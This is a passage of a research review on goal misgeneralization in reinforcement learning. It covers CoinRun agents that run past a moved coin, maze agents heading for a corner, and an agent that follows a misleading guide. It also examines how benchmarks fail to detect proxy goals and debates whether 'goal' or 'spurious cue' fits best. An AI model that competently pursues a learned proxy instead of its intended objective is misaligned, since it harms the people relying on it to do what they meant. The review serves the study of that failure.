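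The second requirement is correct rewards on those levels, and outside of games this may be the harder one to meet. If a designer never imagined a situation, their reward function may not handle it properly. The adversary would make such a mistake worse because it selects levels on which the agent earns less reward than it could. If the function rewards the wrong behavior on a rare level, the agent will get plenty of practice at that behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest treating the goal as uncertain there.

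Armstrong and colleagues' ACE avoids the second demand by having a person choose between two candidate goals. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) uses a large language model to meet both demands. During training, the language model analyzes the agent's policy and identifies scenarios in which the agent might fail. The agent then plays those scenarios, and the language model's preferences between the results are used to train a new reward function. Because the language model replaces the designer in anticipating failures, the method can help only if the model correctly identifies both the proxy and what the designer wanted.

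### Do the older remedies help against a proxy?

More training levels, larger networks, regularization and data augmentation all reduced overfitting in CoinRun. There is little evidence on whether they help prevent agents from learning a proxy goal, and most of it is about the number of levels.

The CoinRun replication by Shah and colleagues suggests that adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. Domain randomization in the three small mazes shows this even more clearly because it generates new levels throughout training. Agents have almost no opportunity to overfit to particular levels, but they still head for the corner when levels that tell the goals apart are rare.

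The only evidence on larger networks is indirect and comes from the same replication, which used a larger network but differed in too many other ways to test the effect of size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't vary network size or compare any regularization or data augmentation methods.

There are some reasons to doubt all of these remedies. If $\alpha$ is 0, both goals earn the same reward, so a remedy can work only by changing which goal is easier for the network to learn. Covering random parts of a maze image, for example, leaves the cheese in the corner whenever it is visible. Flipping the whole maze would move the cheese to another corner, but a designer who thinks of this has in effect thought of moving the cheese. An L2 penalty could help or hurt, and might well favor whichever goal is simpler.

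In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that the usual remedies could even do harm. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the outcomes of its actions and the other predicting the reward those outcomes will bring. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent in new situations. If the second is systematically biased, that improvement also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Their agent is hypothetical, and the PPO agents in these games have no explicit planner of that kind.

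### Asking a mentor

If no level that distinguishes the goals is available before the agent is in use, the agent might still notice that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in a random place. The first agent then played levels where the coin had been moved, and whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that one time step.

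The difficulty is knowing when to ask. Trinh and colleagues first used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. They measured this in five ways, including the entropy of the actor's probabilities and the probability of the most likely action. They set the thresholds for asking from ordinary levels. For example, an agent might ask whenever the probability of its most likely action was lower than in 80% of its time steps on those levels. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels, and they compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

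All five measures improved the agent's score, even when it asked very rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin. It seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

They then tried a detector trained to recognize images unlike those of ordinary levels. It worked better on the activations of the agent's penultimate layer than on the raw image, where the coin covers very few pixels. Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked at random moments, and asking at random was significantly better than using any of the five measures of uncertainty.

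If an agent runs past coins, letting a mentor take over some of its moves will usually improve its score, whatever prompts the mentor to step in. The first result therefore doesn't show that the methods picked better moments than chance, and the comparison with the random baseline didn't show it either. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because many of them come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

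Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on moved-coin levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the mentor should act. Both did far better than asking for help at random, and even better than the mentor playing alone. They aren't practical methods, since anyone who can train on moved-coin levels could train the agent there instead, but they show how much better the timing of requests for help could be.

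The program given the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's penultimate layer requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without. It seemed to have learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, so no method that relies on this state can detect that the coin has moved.

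That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They examined only one layer, near the end of the network, and Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature in the third convolutional layer of a different CoinRun agent. The network may detect the coin early and discard the information later because nothing in training required it. If so, a detector connected to an earlier layer might do better. The choice of layer doesn't affect the uncertainty measures, which depend only on the final output.

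### Saying what the goal is

An agent in CoinRun is rewarded for getting the coin, but it is never told this in words. In *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Giulio Starace proposes describing the task in ordinary language and having the agent act on that description as well as on what it sees. He regards goal misgeneralization as a result of *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the reward for its cause.

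Starace argues for using language because a reward is a single number, so many different tasks can produce the same rewards. A sentence can carry more information and rule out some of those tasks. For example, "get the coin" and "run to the wall" describe different tasks even on a level where they earn the same reward.

The agent must still learn what the instruction means. If every training level comes with the instruction to get the coin, and the coin is always at the wall, the agent can ignore the instruction or learn that "coin" means the wall. Starace therefore considers only agents trained on several tasks. If one instruction sends the agent to the coin and another to a monster, training rewards it for connecting words with objects. A network that has already learned the word from other text might need less of this training.

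Specifying some goals doesn't determine how an agent will treat the rest. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger used a simple environment where they could specify some goals and not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain the choice.

An agent given fairly rich instructions can also get the goal slightly wrong. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that follows text or video prompts. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, it may instead run to and punch the nearest animal of another kind. This seemed to happen less with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often punched the air, while one trained on more data walked to a tree first. These are informal observations, and punching the air could just as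 well be a capability failure.

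## How the design and the measurements differ

An agent can score almost perfectly on a standard Procgen test but badly when someone moves the coin. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for three CoinRun agents. One has memorized its training levels, one has learned to go right, and one has learned to seek the coin. Each number is the percentage of levels on which the agent gets the coin.

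| Agent | Training levels | Held-out levels | Moved-coin levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes levels | 99 | 50 | 58 |
| Goes right | 98 | 97 | 58 |
| Seeks the coin | 98 | 97 | 94 |

The held-out levels identify only the memorizer, which has a generalization gap of 49 points. The other two agents each have a gap of 1 point, so held-out levels alone can't distinguish them. Moving the coin reveals a 36-point difference between them.

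The researcher still needs the held-out levels. The memorizer and the agent that goes right both score 58 on the moved-coin levels, because a moved coin is often close enough to the start for even a clumsy player to run into it. Only the held-out score shows that the agent that goes right can cross a new level.

### What the researchers changed

The experiments differ in what the researchers varied and in whether they changed the training levels, the test levels or both. The last column gives the proxy goal each design could reveal.

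| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Altered levels | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level counts in CoinRun and Procgen | Number of training levels | Generator, rules, training steps | Training | None |
| Moved coin | Coin's position | Obstacles, graphics, reward | Test | Right-hand end |
| Random coins in training | Share of training levels with a random coin | 100,000 levels, network, PPO | Both | Right-hand end |
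| Corner maze and regions | Where the cheese can be in training | Way of building mazes, reward | Training | Upper right corner |
| Gem and line | Color and shape of the objects | Way of building mazes, random placement | Both | Color or shape |
| Keys and Chests | Ratio of keys to chests | Rules, reward | Both | Keys |
| Minimax regret mazes | Share of distinguishing levels, training method | Rules, PPO | Both | Corner, dish or keys |
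| Twenty-four objects | Goal or sequence of goals in training | Kind of maze, network | Both | Any color or shape |

In the corner maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues restricted the training levels and tested the agent on Procgen's ordinary Maze game. A shifted test therefore doesn't need strange levels, since an agent can fail on the standard game if its training was too narrow.

The point at which the researchers named the proxy also matters, because after watching an agent, one can nearly always think of a goal that fits its behavior. Before the team trained its agents on the maze and on Keys and Chests, forum posts from 2019 had described the kind of proxy to look for. In CoinRun, one has little reason to move the coin without suspecting that agents rely on its position. But Langosco and colleagues chose between "right" and "the wall" only after further tests on an agent whose behavior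 they already knew. The 2022 paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization also came after the first experiments, since David Krueger proposed it after he joined the project.

A test designed afterward can still be informative if the rival explanations predict different behavior. Researchers can also test so many alternatives that no single guess matters much. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of 24 colored shapes, tests every agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but these tests cover only preferences about color and shape.

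### The number of levels and the kind of variation

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues write that agents must learn a policy "robust across all axes of variation." This is true only of the features that the generator varies, which in CoinRun don't include the coin's position.

A training set can therefore grow without becoming more varied in where the coin is placed. If none of the training levels place the coin randomly, raising their number from 100,000 to 100 million adds none that do. If 2% of them do, a set of 100,000 levels contains about 2,000 with a randomly placed coin.

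Levels can also vary in the right way and still be too few. In CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters its coins on every level, agents that trained on 100 levels did very badly on new ones. With that game included, the experiments cover all four combinations:

| Training levels | Coin always at the end | Coins in varied places |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Often fails to finish new levels | Scores badly on new levels |
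| 100,000 or more | Crosses new levels but runs past the coin | Crosses new levels and mostly goes for the coin |

The upper right cell isn't strictly comparable with the others, because CoinRun-Platforms is a harder game with different rules. Even so, the results show fairly clearly that the agents learned to play by training on more levels, and where to go by training on a different kind of level.

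None of the CoinRun experiments varied the share and the number of levels with a randomly placed coin together, so they don't show whether the 2% share or the 2,000 levels mattered more. With the 500 training levels that Cobbe and colleagues recommend, a 2% share would be 10 levels. An agent could perhaps memorize those 10 and go right everywhere else.

### One average or several outcomes

Procgen papers usually report average return. On held-out levels this is a reasonable measure of skill, since an agent that plays well will usually collect the reward. On shifted levels, a low average can also come from an agent that plays well but goes to the wrong place.

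Suppose that, out of every 100 levels with a moved coin, the memorizer from the first table dies or gets stuck on 38 and reaches the end without the coin on 4. The agent that goes right dies or gets stuck on 3 and reaches the end without the coin on 39. Both have an average reward of 5.8 points, so only the counts show that the memorizer has a capability failure and the other agent has the wrong goal.

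Normalized return adds to the confusion because Cobbe and colleagues set its zero on ordinary levels, and that zero doesn't carry over to levels with the coin somewhere else. Armstrong and colleagues' ordinary agent got the coin on about 59% of moved-coin levels, a normalized return of 0.18. In a Procgen table, that score would suggest the agent had barely learned to play. Their scripted player, which ignores the screen, would score 0.11, although zero is supposed to represent a trivial score.

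Langosco and colleagues counted separate outcomes in CoinRun, but not on the same levels. They give no counts for Keys and Chests, only a plot of average return and words such as "routinely" and "occasionally."

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also proposes a formal test, which compares how well a goal and a simple rule for reacting each explain an agent's path. The paper applies the test only in a small gridworld, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In the games, researchers still have to decide which outcomes to count.

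### Different baselines for different questions

Keshari's random floor is a useful baseline on held-out levels, but on moved-coin levels the invisible coin is more informative.

A test with moved coins also needs an upper reference score, because moving the coin can make a level easier or harder. An agent trained on moved-coin levels, like the mentor in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, can provide one. Without it, a researcher can't tell how much of a drop in score is due to the agent's goal and how much is due to coins being harder to reach.

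How researchers count outcomes can affect a result as much as the baseline does. In the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, the 89% figure excludes mazes where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding mazes where the agent had to pass through the gem to reach the line. If they kept those mazes, an agent heading for the line would have counted as choosing the gem, and the true preference for the gem would be somewhat weaker than reported.

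### Runs, episodes and videos

The older experiments have better statistics. Cobbe and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each point on their main CoinRun curves, so the choice of test levels changes a success rate by at most about 1 percentage point either way. For Procgen, they trained three or four agents per result instead of five and plotted the spread between them.

Some of the tests by Langosco and colleagues are much smaller. The 89% for the yellow gem comes from 102 episodes, so its margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The agent went through the end wall all 114 times, which is stronger evidence than a sample of that size usually gives. An agent that went through only 97% of the time would have about a 3% chance of doing so 114 times in a row.

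For a claim about what a training method produces, the number of agents usually matters more than the number of episodes, because running more episodes does not show how much agents differ from each other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed a hundred agents to see how common each preference between two objects was.

Scores from the older protocol don't always describe a single agent. In six of the eleven codebases that Keshari found testing on held-out levels, the test runs while the agent is still training, and the reported score is a running average over recent episodes. The network changes during those episodes, so the average combines results from different versions of the agent. The shifted tests in CoinRun and the mazes used networks that had finished training.

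Both groups also published videos. Cobbe and colleagues' videos only illustrate what the game looks like when an agent plays it well. Videos matter more in the later work because they show where an agent went, which a score can't show. But Langosco and colleagues present theirs as examples of goal misgeneralization, so the videos can't show how often it happens. Armstrong and colleagues' descriptions of single levels can't show this either.

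### What the older protocol does better

A held-out test can reveal failures that nobody predicted. If an agent has learned something that fails on new levels from the same generator, it will score lower on those levels. Researchers can also run the same test on Procgen's sixteen games with little extra work, and others can reuse the seeds to repeat the experiment on the same training levels.

A shifted test can detect only the proxy its designer thought of. Suppose a fourth agent in the first table had learned to go to anything yellow. If the coin were the only yellow object on these levels, this agent would match the coin seeker in all three columns. It would fail only if someone added a yellow object that wasn't a coin. Passing the moved-coin test therefore rules out one wrong goal, and there is no standard list of others to test for.

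Two teams' scores on shifted levels can be compared only if both teams changed the level generator in the same way and counted the same outcomes.

Neither test replaces the other. Moving the coin is a good example of how researchers can use the control over levels that Kirk and colleagues had called for.

### Has practice changed?

A sample of 15 recent papers suggests that researchers who use Procgen as a benchmark still rely mainly on held-out levels. The sample comes from a search for twelve phrases, including "Procgen" and "CoinRun", in a collection of arXiv preprints that may be incomplete, and it contains the papers from January 2025 or later whose text showed that their agents had trained on these games. The classification of each paper's tests is based mostly on short passages about the experiments, so it could miss an additional test described elsewhere in the paper.

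| Levels in the test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Held-out levels only | 9 |
| Shifted levels | 1 |
| Training levels only | 1 |
| A sequence of changing tasks | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 |

None of the 15 appears to include a test that separates an intended goal from a proxy.

In a typical study from August 2026, Chen and colleagues followed the standard 200-level protocol for the easy setting and reported a mean normalized return of 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. This is a sensible test of whether more stable training leads to better play. They also call it a test of "cross-distribution performance", which is misleading because the same generator makes both the training levels and the unseen ones.

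The other eight held-out studies have a variety of aims:

- Keshari examined the measurements themselves, while Trumpp and colleagues changed the network and Güzel and colleagues trained agents inside a learned imitation of the games.
- *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) concerns learning from human demonstrations in Maze and Heist, the two games that Langosco and colleagues altered for their other experiments.
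- *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks what each part of the network learns.
- *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a new training method on eight games.
- The last two, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) and *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), are about simpler networks and about predicting generalization.

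The shared protocol varies more than its reputation suggests. These nine papers agree on the kind of test much more than on a scale for comparing results. The number of training levels ranges from 20 in "Leveraging weights signals" to 1,000 in Trumpp and colleagues' hard setting. Chen and colleagues normalize scores with the original constants, while the study of actor and critic representations divides them by PPO's score in each game.

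Only *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, uses a shifted test. Agents train on easy levels of eleven Procgen games and are tested on hard ones. This shift raises the difficulty without putting two goals in conflict, so a low score most likely reflects a lack of skill.

In *ARROW* (2026), an agent learns six versions of CoinRun one after another. Each variant uses a single setting in the released software, such as one that removes the backgrounds or stops centering the image on the character. Moving the coin requires changing the generator's code. That is not much work, but it may be part of the reason researchers have varied CoinRun's look more readily than its goal. The other sequence of changing tasks, in *Plasticine* (2025), gives the agent a new level every 2 million steps to study whether it can keep learning.

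*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains its agents on 200 levels and reports scores from the same 200. This suits a study of how agents learn across many levels at once, but the scores don't measure performance on new levels. It is unclear whether *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) and *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which use six and three of the games respectively, test on held-out levels.

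The sample can't show a change over time by itself, because there is no comparable sample from before 2021. Keshari's audit covers twelve codebases, eight from 2019 to 2021 and four from 2023 or later. Seven of the earlier eight and all four of the later ones test on held-out levels. Keshari wasn't looking for shifted tests and may have missed some, but nothing in the audit suggests that researchers abandoned the older protocol.

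The search also left out studies that are modeled on Procgen experiments but use other games. For example, the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and the 24-object study both use custom-built mazes. Research on goal misgeneralization has continued, but much of it has moved to simpler games where researchers can control more of what varies.

A moved-coin test would add little to many of the 15 papers, which are about speed or stability. It would matter more for the two on simplicity and prediction. The simplicity study added a complexity penalty to the actor and reports better generalization in four games. Such a penalty might also make a simple proxy like going right easier to learn than seeking the coin, and testing on held-out levels can't show whether it does. "Leveraging weights signals" tries to predict how well an agent will generalize, which it measures by the agent's score on 500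 unseen CoinRun levels, so the agent in the first table that always goes right would count as generalizing almost perfectly.

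## Whether "goal" is the right word for what the agents learned

An agent that runs past a coin to the end of a CoinRun level looks as if it wants to reach the end. More plainly, the network learned to press certain buttons when certain things appear on the screen, and this stopped earning rewards when the coin moved. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. each proposed a definition of goal misgeneralization that includes criteria for when it is justified to describe an agent as having a goal. Some of the experiments meet one definition but not the other.

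### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their test from a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and two coauthors. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. On the first, an *agent* produced the path by choosing moves that lead to some goal. On the second, a *device* produced it by following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". (This is a narrower use of "agent" than the usual one in reinforcement learning, where any trained program counts.)

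Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so each explanation averages over many candidates. For the agent explanation, the probability of the path is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function that represents a goal, and $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is that goal's weight before anyone looks at the path. The probability under the device explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is a weighted average of the same form, taken over rules instead of goals. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the changed environment and, on average over its paths there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

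The same quantities can be used to find the goals that best explain a path, since the probability of each goal given the path is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. Several goals may explain the path equally well. Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from behavior. The same behavior can be optimal under two reward functions in every situation observed so far, even if their optimal behaviors differ elsewhere.

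To calculate $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$, a researcher needs a model of how something with the goal $R$ would act. A popular model makes a path's probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so one more point of reward makes the path about 2.7 times as likely. Another option is to train a network on each reward function and record the paths it takes, but nobody could do this for a large set of goals.

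### Four kinds of hand-made paths

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld where the player can move up, down, left or right. They constructed the paths by hand, so none came from a trained network such as a Procgen agent. Every square the player can reach was a candidate goal. A goal-seeker usually moves toward its goal but sometimes moves at random, and the calculation averages over every rate of random moves. A device's only input is whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

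| Type of path | How it was made | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest route to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 50 random moves, or the memorized route if the player comes across it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
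| Robust | Shortest route to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the last column follows from

$$p(\text{agt}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

For the capability failure, the entries 72 and 69 differ by 3, which gives $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05, but the printed figure is 0.0674. Rounding can explain this, because unrounded values that differ by 2.63 would give the printed figure.

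The test separates the aimless paths from the three purposeful kinds, as intended. It doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from success, which is why the definition also requires a low reward. The label "device" doesn't mean that the device explanation is a good one. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of $4^{-50}$, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. On the capability failure, the device explanation does about as well as pure chance and the agent explanation does slightly worse, so neither really explains the behavior.

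These results show that the calculation gives sensible answers on paths designed to be clear-cut, but not how it would classify the agents in the games. Four kinds of squares and four moves allow $4^4=256$ rules, including "keep moving right". A similar rule for CoinRun, such as "run right and jump when something is in the way", might explain many of the real agent's paths quite well. Blind and scripted players got the coin surprisingly often with rules about that simple. If someone could run the test on CoinRun, the agent might be classified as a device, in which case its failure wouldn't be goal misgeneralization under the formal definition.

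The corner maze is a better case for the word "goal". A mouse that always follows the left-hand wall would eventually reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze, but usually after long detours, and the rule would not make it stop there. A researcher who knows that the mouse is heading for the corner can predict its route much better.

Nobody has run the test on either game. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, because it doesn't naturally fit a system of several agents.

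### A definition based on what the network could quickly learn

Shah and colleagues avoid probabilities and define capabilities and goals through tasks:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well there, compared with learning from scratch.
- Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the task well without any tuning.

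Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything.

The first requirement is stricter than anything in the definition by Langosco and colleagues. Suppose a network in the maze can't recognize cheese at the lower left because it has only ever seen cheese at the upper right. If it heads competently for the upper right and earns little reward, it meets that definition, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure unless a little tuning fixed it. The same goes for an agent in Keys and Chests that keeps collecting keys because it can't tell when it has enough.

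Some evidence suggests that the CoinRun agent meets the stricter condition. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent got the coin clearly more often after practicing on moved-coin levels for only 0.05% as much as it had originally trained. It already had most of the skills it needed. But the definition doesn't say how quick the tuning must be, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

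Their definition also applies to systems much simpler than a neural network. In one example, a program learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by choosing three weights, for price, number of stops and night travel. The intended weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes all three and especially stops. In the training examples, she takes expensive nonstop flights at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices just as well, and a program that learns them later books her an expensive night flight when a better one is available. It has the "goal" of booking expensive night flights only in the sense that its three weights give those flights higher scores.

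They also apply the term to image classifiers. In one of their examples, a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf photographs, which they say can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more reluctant to extend the term, arguing that capabilities and goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, they argue, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward.

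### The case for calling it a spurious cue

The wolf classifier learned to rely on snow, a *spurious cue* that accompanied the right answer in training without being the reason for it. Hardly anyone would say that the classifier wants snow. One can describe the CoinRun agent the same way. The right-hand end accompanied the reward on every training level, and the network learned to rely on it. When the coin was moved, the right-hand end no longer predicted the reward.

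This description explains most of what researchers found. Training on levels where the cue is unreliable makes agents rely on it less. Making the cue easier to see, as with the dish that appeared in six grids instead of one, makes the problem worse. The choice between a yellow gem and a colored line seems to depend partly on which color channel the network uses. None of these explanations requires assuming that the agent has a goal, and the one about color channels led to a new experiment.

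Saying that an agent has a goal can also suggest behavior that doesn't occur. Someone who wanted to reach the wall at the end of a level would stop there, but the CoinRun agent ran through the wall when it could. In Keys and Chests, the agent's visits to the inventory display look more like a response to the sight of keys than a wish to own them.

A spurious cue explains why training went wrong, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do afterward. An agent that relies on the wrong cue might wander, freeze or travel efficiently to the wrong place. The word "goal" describes the last of these, so saying that an agent has a goal is compatible with saying that it relies on a spurious cue. "Goal" seems well justified for the corner maze, because the short description "it goes to the corner" predicts where the mouse will end up in thousands of mazes. But for CoinRun, "a tendency to run right"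 describes nearly all the observed behavior.

The commenters under the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco were less doubtful about CoinRun. Rohin Shah singled it out as a particularly clear case of robust capabilities with the wrong objective. Nobody in the thread argued that the agents had merely learned a spurious cue, but one of Jacob Hilton's technical comments is relevant to whether they had.

jbkjr and Langosco had repeated part of OpenAI's analysis of its own CoinRun agent on moved-coin levels. On ordinary levels, one feature of the network appeared to detect coins. On moved-coin levels, several features responded to images with coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or colored ground. They called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspected that the way the network detects coins depends on the surroundings.

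Hilton gave two possible reasons why the coin feature might have less effect on the critic's prediction on the moved-coin levels. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might use that response less. He thought it was probably both and suggested checking. A weaker response in the early layers would be partly a failure to recognize the coin, which is closer to a capability failure, while less use of the response in the later layers fits better with a wrong goal. He also noted that jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to select the features and to measure their effect, so they could have missed a coin feature with a weak effect.

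The post says a more rigorous definition of an agent's objective would be desirable, and adamShimi agreed in his comment. jbkjr and Langosco didn't reply in the thread, but the 2022 paper's test with agents and devices is in effect an answer.

### What other researchers had already found

By 2021, mainstream researchers had described several related failures without using the word "goal". In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that rely on parts of the image that have nothing to do with how the game works. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right. The on-screen timer runs in step with the agent's progress, and maps of what the network responds to showed that the network relied strongly on it. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, including the timer, could still earn 5,000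 points on its training levels.

On unseen levels, agents that saw the whole screen earned far less. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average on those levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small Nature-CNN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The improvement was real but small, so the timer was only part of the problem. Song and colleagues mention clouds and textures as other likely cues, since the background moves backward as the character moves forward.

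Song and colleagues also built a mathematical version with a linear policy. The policy receives 100 numbers computed the same way on every level and 1,000 computed differently on each level. Either group is enough to choose the right action on a single training level, so the policy can use the first group, the second, or any mixture of the two. They proved for a simplified case that ordinary training, which starts from random weights, never entirely removes the reliance on the second group.

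de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, looked at networks that copy an expert instead of learning from rewards. In their main illustration, a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions very well but is useless once the network has to drive by itself.

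They added the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, but worse at playing. They found the same pattern in an earlier driving study. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and collided almost twice as often. Held-out recordings didn't reveal the problem because the misleading connection holds in them too, as it does in held-out CoinRun levels.

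Two broader papers named the general pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos and colleagues, collects examples from image recognition, language, fairness and agents. Langosco and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, for the idea of underspecification, which they use to explain why the corner maze can go wrong.

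### Habits that agents create for themselves

In all of these examples, the misleading connection was already in the training data or the game. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) showed that an agent can also create one through its own behavior, which the paper calls *policy confounding*. Its main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must remember the color. Reaching the matching goal earns 1 point, reaching the other loses 1, and each step subtracts 0.1.

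An agent that might take any path through the maze needs both the signal and its location to choose the correct goal. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so once it is on a path, its location is enough and it no longer needs to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushes the agent from one path onto the other. Agents trained with PPO did much worse on the ice because they could no longer choose the correct goal.

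An agent that slips onto the purple path after a green signal and continues to the purple goal has competently reached the wrong place. This could be called goal misgeneralization, but "habit", Suau and colleagues' term, describes it at least as well. *Breaking Habits* (2025) counts the findings of Song and colleagues as evidence of policy confounding, but treats the work of de Haan and colleagues as a different case because an agent that learns by imitation doesn't help create the misleading connection.

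Suau and colleagues also distinguish their work from that of Langosco and colleagues, who they say deliberately added the misleading features to the training levels. That is true of the corner maze, but the coin's position in CoinRun came from OpenAI's original design.

### Was it the first demonstration?

The earlier findings weaken Langosco and colleagues' claim to be the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, but they don't refute it. Song and colleagues measured how badly the Sonic agents did on new levels, but didn't ask whether the agents were competently doing something else. The car that didn't brake wasn't pursuing any particular goal, and it learned from an expert instead of from rewards. The maze with ice would be a stronger counterexample, but it came two years after the first preprint on the altered Procgen games.

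The claim therefore holds for deep reinforcement learning if it requires an agent that visibly keeps its skills and uses them for an identifiable wrong aim. The more general lesson, that a network can do well on familiar and held-out data while relying on the wrong feature, was already well known. Langosco and colleagues credit two works from 2019 as perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between capabilities and goals. They also cite a 2018 paper that called the difference between what a system was trained for and what it seems to pursue the "reward-result gap".

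### Can competence make the failure worse?

Langosco and colleagues argue that this failure needs a separate name, even if the agents only learned spurious cues, because of the harm a skilled agent can do. Random behavior seldom leads to very unusual and very bad situations, but an agent that can plan a route around obstacles can reliably reach one if its goal happens to lie there.

CoinRun can't support this part of the argument, because an agent that misses the coin and one that dies both score zero. The best evidence comes from another experiment by Shah and colleagues. The agent moves through a 3D world and must visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. In training, a second player often shows it the correct order, so the agent learns to follow that player.

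Shah and colleagues then replaced the guide with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards. A player moving at random would usually score 0 or 1, and the agent scored far below that. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. In this environment, the agent clearly did worse by skillfully following the wrong guide than by getting stuck.

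In another of their experiments, an agent does worse as it becomes more skilled. It earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. At first the agent is clumsy and the trees are plentiful. As it improves, its reward rises, but then it cuts down nearly every tree and earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave most trees alone when few are left. In a version where trees can't grow back once they are all gone, the agent cannot recover.

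Shah and colleagues describe the agent at its early peak as having the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible. One could also say that it hadn't yet learned what happens when trees run out, because it had never chopped well enough to use them up. Either way, its growing skill created the situation it couldn't handle. This fits the warning by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann about competence and biased goals, though the experiment doesn't test the kind of planner they have in mind.

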